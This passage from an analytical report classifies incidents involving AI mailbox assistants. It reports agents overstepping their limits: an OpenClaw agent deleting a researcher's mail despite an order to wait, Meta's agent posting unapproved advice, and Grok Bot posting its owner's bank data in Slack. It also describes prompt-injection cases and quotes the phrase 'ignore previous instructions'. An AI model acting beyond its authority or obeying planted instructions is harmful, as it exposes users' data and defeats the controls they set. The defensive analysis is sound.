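3. An assistant error: the assistant does something harmful that its user did not want, again without an attacker.
4. A harmful attack: someone uses an assistant or its connector against a real organisation, and the organisation or the people whose data it holds suffer harm.

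The classes are based on what happened, not on potential harm. EchoLeak could have exposed far more than any of the assistant errors below, but it counts as a demonstrated flaw. If a criminal had used it to steal a firm's mail, that theft would have counted as a harmful attack.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that makes a similar distinction. In 2024 researchers found that Slack's AI assistant could leak data from private channels. The OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024) classes this as a plausible future harm rather than an incident, because Slack fixed the flaw before any "documented damage". A theft that nobody noticed would be classed the same way, because it would not have been documented.

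A hostile email that reaches a mailbox but achieves nothing is an attempt, and fits none of the four classes. It is good evidence that criminals are interested, but not that they have succeeded.

### Copilot and the confidential label

On 21 January 2026, Microsoft customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, even though their firms had set up a data loss prevention rule to stop it. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's service advisory of 3 February, which attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by 24 February.

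The fault was therefore active for at least about three weeks. It may have lasted much longer, because it could have gone unnoticed before the first complaint. Office 365 IT Pros called for a report explaining whether the fault had always existed or a later change had introduced it.

A fault limited to two folders can still expose messages that other people wrote. When a payroll officer answers an employee's message about an illness, the reply usually quotes the original, and a copy of the reply is saved in Sent Items. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could read entire threads this way.

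Microsoft replied that nobody had gained access to "information they weren't already authorized to see". In its statement in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft said Copilot had returned only emails that the user had written. It acknowledged that it had not meant Copilot to behave this way.

The reply is correct but incomplete. Copilot works with the user's own access, so the fault did not show the officer's sent mail to the warehouse supervisor. But a firm creates this rule to keep the text away from the model, even when the user may read it. Once Copilot repeats a confidential email in an answer, the text is also in the saved chat, where compliance staff can search it. A hostile email retrieved by the same request could also have contained instructions for the assistant to send the text out, though Microsoft reported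 no such case. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is hard to accept because the rule did not block what it was written to block.

The OECD monitor's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) is harsher than Microsoft's account, describing unauthorised processing that led to privacy breaches. An AI system wrote that summary, and the OECD does not present the monitor's entries as its official view. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Microsoft described what people could see, while the monitor's entry covers what the software processed. Microsoft has confirmed that a control failed and Copilot used emails that firms had set it to exclude.

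A firm can check such a rule itself. Office 365 IT Pros sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and, after the fix had arrived, asked Copilot about it. Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. Repeating the test in each folder every month would take an administrator a few minutes.

### The agent that deleted a researcher's mail

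In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab who works on making AI systems do what people intend, described losing control of an OpenClaw agent. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue then connected it to a real inbox that was much larger and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete. According to TechBriefly (2026), the request ended with "don't action until I tell you to".

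The agent started deleting messages anyway. Yue could not stop it from a phone and ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost the instruction during "context compaction". A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task exceeds the limit, the agent software replaces the earlier text with a summary. The real inbox was big enough to trigger this step, and the summary left out the instruction to wait.

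Accounts of the damage vary. TechBriefly put the loss at more than 200 emails, while The Star (2026) wrote that the agent deleted messages "by the thousands". The AI Incident Database says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them. At an industry conference the following month, the AI researcher Kate Crawford said the agent had deleted the entire inbox (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). These accounts don't corroborate one another, because the story rests on what Yue posted. It is reasonable to believe that the agent deleted mail against instructions, but not to rely on any particular number.

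Yue called trusting the test a "rookie mistake." A trial on a small mailbox can't reveal a fault that appears only in a large one, so a firm should test on a mailbox about as full as the payroll officer's. Yue's order to wait was only a sentence in the model's input, which the software could drop, whereas denying the agent permission to delete would have prevented any deletion.

### Meta's internal agent

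The following month, Meta had a more serious problem with an agent of its own. An engineer used the agent, which worked much like OpenClaw, to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted a wrong answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee acted on it, and for almost two hours some Meta staff could open company and user data they were not entitled to see.

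This is the best documented of the three assistant errors because The Information, which first reported it, drew on internal messages and an incident report. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). The company confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled".

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, disputed that the agent had gone rogue. Clayton said that it had only answered a question, as a person could have done, and that the forum post carried a notice that a bot had written it. Clayton also said the engineer who followed the advice could have prevented the incident by checking it first. The Verge responded that a person might have tested the advice before sharing it.

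Clayton is right that the data was exposed only after a person decided to act on the agent's answer. But the agent also acted when it posted that answer to a forum without the engineer's approval. Requiring approval might not have helped much, since an engineer who trusted the answer would have posted it anyway. The bigger problem was that one employee, acting on unchecked advice, could give colleagues access to sensitive data they had no right to see.

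Before this incident, Crawford had complained of "accountability laundering", in which a company blames its algorithm for a decision. Meta instead blamed an employee. Both explanations leave out the company's choice to let the agent post.

The agent did not need access to anyone's mailbox for this. A mailbox assistant could cause the same kind of harm by replying to a whole department with wrong advice about who should have access to the payroll folder.

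### A bank balance in the company Slack

In early October 2026, the technology investor and founder Shane Mac wrote that an AI agent had posted his personal bank balances in his company's Slack under his name. The post was a "monthly financial audit" that listed his spending, down to card payments and the drains for a home gym he was building in a barn. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) describes screenshots in which Mac confronts the agent. The agent replied that it was to blame and offered to delete the post from the executives' channel.

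The agent was Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. A user can have several bots. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), they share a computer in the cloud, sign in to the user's existing tools, work across apps and inboxes, and "only come back when something needs your approval". *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links the leak to the shared computer. On a shared computer, a bot that writes to colleagues may be able to reach figures that another bot collected for a private task.

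The account comes from Mac, who had connected the agent to both the bank and Slack. The harm was modest because the data were his own and the readers were colleagues. The same mistake in a payroll mailbox could expose 500 people's salaries to the sales team.

Most limits on outbound channels would not have prevented the post. A company's own Slack is an approved destination, so a rule against sending data outside the firm would not have blocked the message. The firm would have needed a rule about which employees may see which information, or a bot with no access to the bank account. The post also appeared under Mac's name, so a colleague could have assumed he wrote it.

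### The cases side by side

One theft involving a related kind of product was certainly a harmful attack, though it did not involve prompt injection or any other way of fooling a model. In August 2025, thieves took customer records from hundreds of companies using stolen access tokens, the digital keys that let a connector sign in. The tokens came from Drift, an AI chat product for sales teams owned by the company Salesloft. Drift mainly chats with visitors to a company's website, so it is at best a borderline mailbox assistant, but Google reported that the thieves also used tokens from its email connector to read mail in a very small number of Workspace accounts.

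The table sorts the main cases by class. "None shown" means that the researchers demonstrated the attack without showing harm to anyone else.

| Case | Date | Class | Access involved | Confirmed harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | August 2024 | Demonstrated flaw | Private Slack channels | None documented before the fix | OECD |
| EchoLeak (Copilot) | Public June 2025 | Demonstrated flaw | Mail and files | None shown | Reddy and Gujral |
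| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT) | Reported June 2025 | Demonstrated flaw | Gmail and web browsing | None shown | Radware |
| Drift Email | August 2025 | Harmful attack | Stolen tokens for a mail connector | Thieves read mail in a few accounts | Google |
| Superhuman | Reported December 2025 | Demonstrated flaw | Mail and Google Forms | None shown | PromptArmor |
| Copilot and labelled mail | January to February 2026 | Control failure | Sent Items and Drafts | Copilot used mail that firms had barred | Office 365 IT Pros |
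| OpenClaw and Yue's inbox | February 2026 | Assistant error | Reading and deleting mail | Deleted mail, by the owner's account | AI Incident Database |
| Meta's internal agent | March 2026 | Assistant error | Internal forum | Staff could open restricted data for almost two hours | The Verge |
| SearchLeak (Copilot) | 2026 | Demonstrated flaw | Mailbox search | None shown | Varonis |
| Grok Bot in Slack | October 2026 | Assistant error | Bank account and Slack | Colleagues could see the owner's finances | Tangermann |
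| ReLeak (Copilot) | Public December 2026 | Demonstrated flaw | Mail, file creation and code | None known to Cato | Simonovich |

Six of the 11 cases are demonstrated flaws. All three assistant errors involved agents that could act without waiting for a person, and none of those agents was Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude working in an office mailbox. None of the 11 cases is a theft of a firm's mail by prompt injection, as in the payroll example.

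### Who is planting instructions in live systems

Criminals have begun to target AI assistants through email. In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the email security company Barracuda had found phishing messages designed to manipulate both the human reader and, through hidden instructions, an AI assistant. Five days later, Arntz (2026) covered the threat for Malwarebytes, another security company, in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*.

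Emails like the fake supplier's are therefore no longer hypothetical. Finding one proves an attempt, but to prove a theft, an investigator would also have to show that an assistant retrieved the message, followed the instruction and sent something out.

Ordinary companies plant instructions for AI assistants too. In February 2026 Microsoft described websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the prompt included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 60 days. These companies wanted assistants to recommend them and weren't after anyone's mail, but an assistant that has stored "this supplier is trustworthy" may be less useful to a payroll officer checking that supplier's invoice.

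The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a more intrusive case, in which Alibaba's cloud business had been prompting AI agents to reveal their operating instructions and data from the machines they were running on. The company described this as a measure against abuse and said in December that it would stop. The case fits the definition of prompt injection whatever the motive, but it would count as a harmful attack only if an agent had complied and someone had been harmed as a result.

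### The spam that looked like prompt injection

In September 2026, Microsoft published the best evidence from live email. Its researchers came across it while looking for prompt injections written in invisible characters, the method FireTail had used against Gemini. These "tag" characters mirror the ordinary alphabet, but most programs don't display them.

The first version of the search picked up harmless emails containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, because those emojis use the characters it was looking for. After the researchers excluded these emojis, most of the remaining matches came from security products, mailbox providers and people testing the technique.

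The number of messages flagged by the search then jumped from about 21,000 on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day. Weekday counts reached 2.37 million and stayed high until the middle of May, while weekend counts fell almost to zero.

The researchers found no instructions to an AI in the messages they sampled. Spammers offering business loans had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding", so that a filter looking for the word would miss it but the recipient would still see it as normal. Most of the messages came from about 150 finance-themed domains, and the spammers sent them through a legitimate marketing service. Other layers of Microsoft's filtering caught over 99% of the messages without relying on the invisible characters.

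Anyone who had counted emails with hidden characters as prompt injections would have reported millions of attacks that never took place. If criminals had been sending invisible instructions to assistants in bulk during the earlier, quiet period, this search should have found them, but it mostly found tests and harmless mail. However, the search covered only one way of hiding text, so it would have missed white text on a white background, as well as an email like EchoLeak's that reads as a routine office request.

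### Why counts of web pages do not measure email

The largest survey of planted instructions, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, covers the web and reports 15,387 of them. Of these, 12,075 came from a search of 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025. The rest came from searching for suspicious phrases on two search engines for internet-connected machines. Among the web addresses alone, about eight pages in every million contained a planted instruction.

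That rate is weak evidence about the payroll officer's inbox. Site operators had written about 81% of those 12,075 injections into their own pages, often to obstruct or identify the programs that copy web content for AI companies. The most common template was a command for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. The closest web equivalent to emailing the payroll officer is commenting on someone else's site, because both put text in another person's space. Only 220 of the injections were in comments or similar posts.

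The survey also relied on a search for 3,963 known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". The researchers checked the matches, and more than half of those from the web addresses were something else, such as a tutorial about prompt injection. This check makes the confirmed cases reliable, but the search would miss any injection phrased like normal correspondence. The finding that 99% of injections tried to override the model's task directly therefore partly reflects the choice of search phrases.

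Mail also differs from the web in ways that could raise or lower the true rate. Filters delete much hostile email before delivery, which would lower it. But an attacker can send an email directly to one payroll officer, whereas a web page reaches only the agents that visit it, so even a very low rate could include the messages that matter most. Nobody outside the mail providers and security companies can search millions of private mailboxes to measure the rate.

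### How much the record misses

One view is that large-scale theft through mailbox assistants is still unproven, and that firms should not pay for protection as if such theft were routine. The opposing view is that these thefts would rarely become known.

The label failure shows how easily a firm can miss a problem. A writer at Office 365 IT Pros, who covers Microsoft 365 for a living, learned of the fault from a reader's comment, and Microsoft's advisory indicated that the writer's own organisation was affected. By the time the writer ran a test, Microsoft had fixed the fault on its servers. An ordinary customer would have been even less likely to notice it. Microsoft did not reveal how many organisations were affected, according to PhoneArena's *Copilot has been reading your emails for weeks without your consent*. A silent fix protects everyone quickly, but it also means that customers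 are not prompted to check whether anyone used the flaw against them.

By the time customers hear about a flaw, the logs that would show whether an attacker used it may have expired. Stolen data also doesn't usually show where it came from. If a criminal empties an employee's bank account, the details could have come from the payroll mailbox, a phishing site or a breach at a shop.

Reporting duties are also limited. A European firm can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, and regulators don't normally publish the reports they receive. American state laws mostly cover particular kinds of personal data, such as bank account or social security numbers, so a stolen price list may never appear in any official record. A firm whose confidential drafts turned up in Copilot's answers could reasonably have decided it had nothing to report, because no outsider saw them.

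Public databases depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database created its entry on Yue's inbox almost four months after the event and lists one news report. The three assistant errors became known because Yue and Mac chose to post about them and because The Information saw Meta's internal documents. A payroll clerk whose assistant deleted 200 emails would probably tell only the IT department.

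An experiment by the security company Dragos gives a better idea of how much can leak unnoticed. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing a unique web address and valid-looking login details that nobody else had. Strangers visited the addresses and used the logins, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos found evidence of break-ins at providers and of intermediaries reading customers' prompts. The experiment did not test mailbox assistants or prompt injection, but the leaks were real, and Dragos detected them only because it had planted the addresses and logins.

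Undercounting is a better explanation for a few missing cases than for many. A careful thief could plausibly have taken one firm's mail through an assistant undetected. A campaign against thousands of firms would be much harder to hide, because some victims would keep good logs and some would trace the fraud that followed. Security companies also have a strong commercial reason to publicise the first confirmed theft, and they already publish demonstrations and failed attempts. Criminals may not need the technique yet, since ordinary phishing still works and doesn't depend on which assistant the victim uses. The evidence therefore fits a small number of undetected, targeted thefts better than it fits either mass theft or no theft.

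A firm can improve the evidence about its own mailboxes by copying Dragos's method. The payroll officer's employer could place a fake message in the mailbox, containing a login that exists nowhere else, and set an alarm to go off if anyone tries it. The firm would then learn that someone had read its payroll mail, possibly while the logs still covered the day it happened. The alarm would not prove that the assistant was to blame, because a stolen password or a dishonest colleague could also expose the message.
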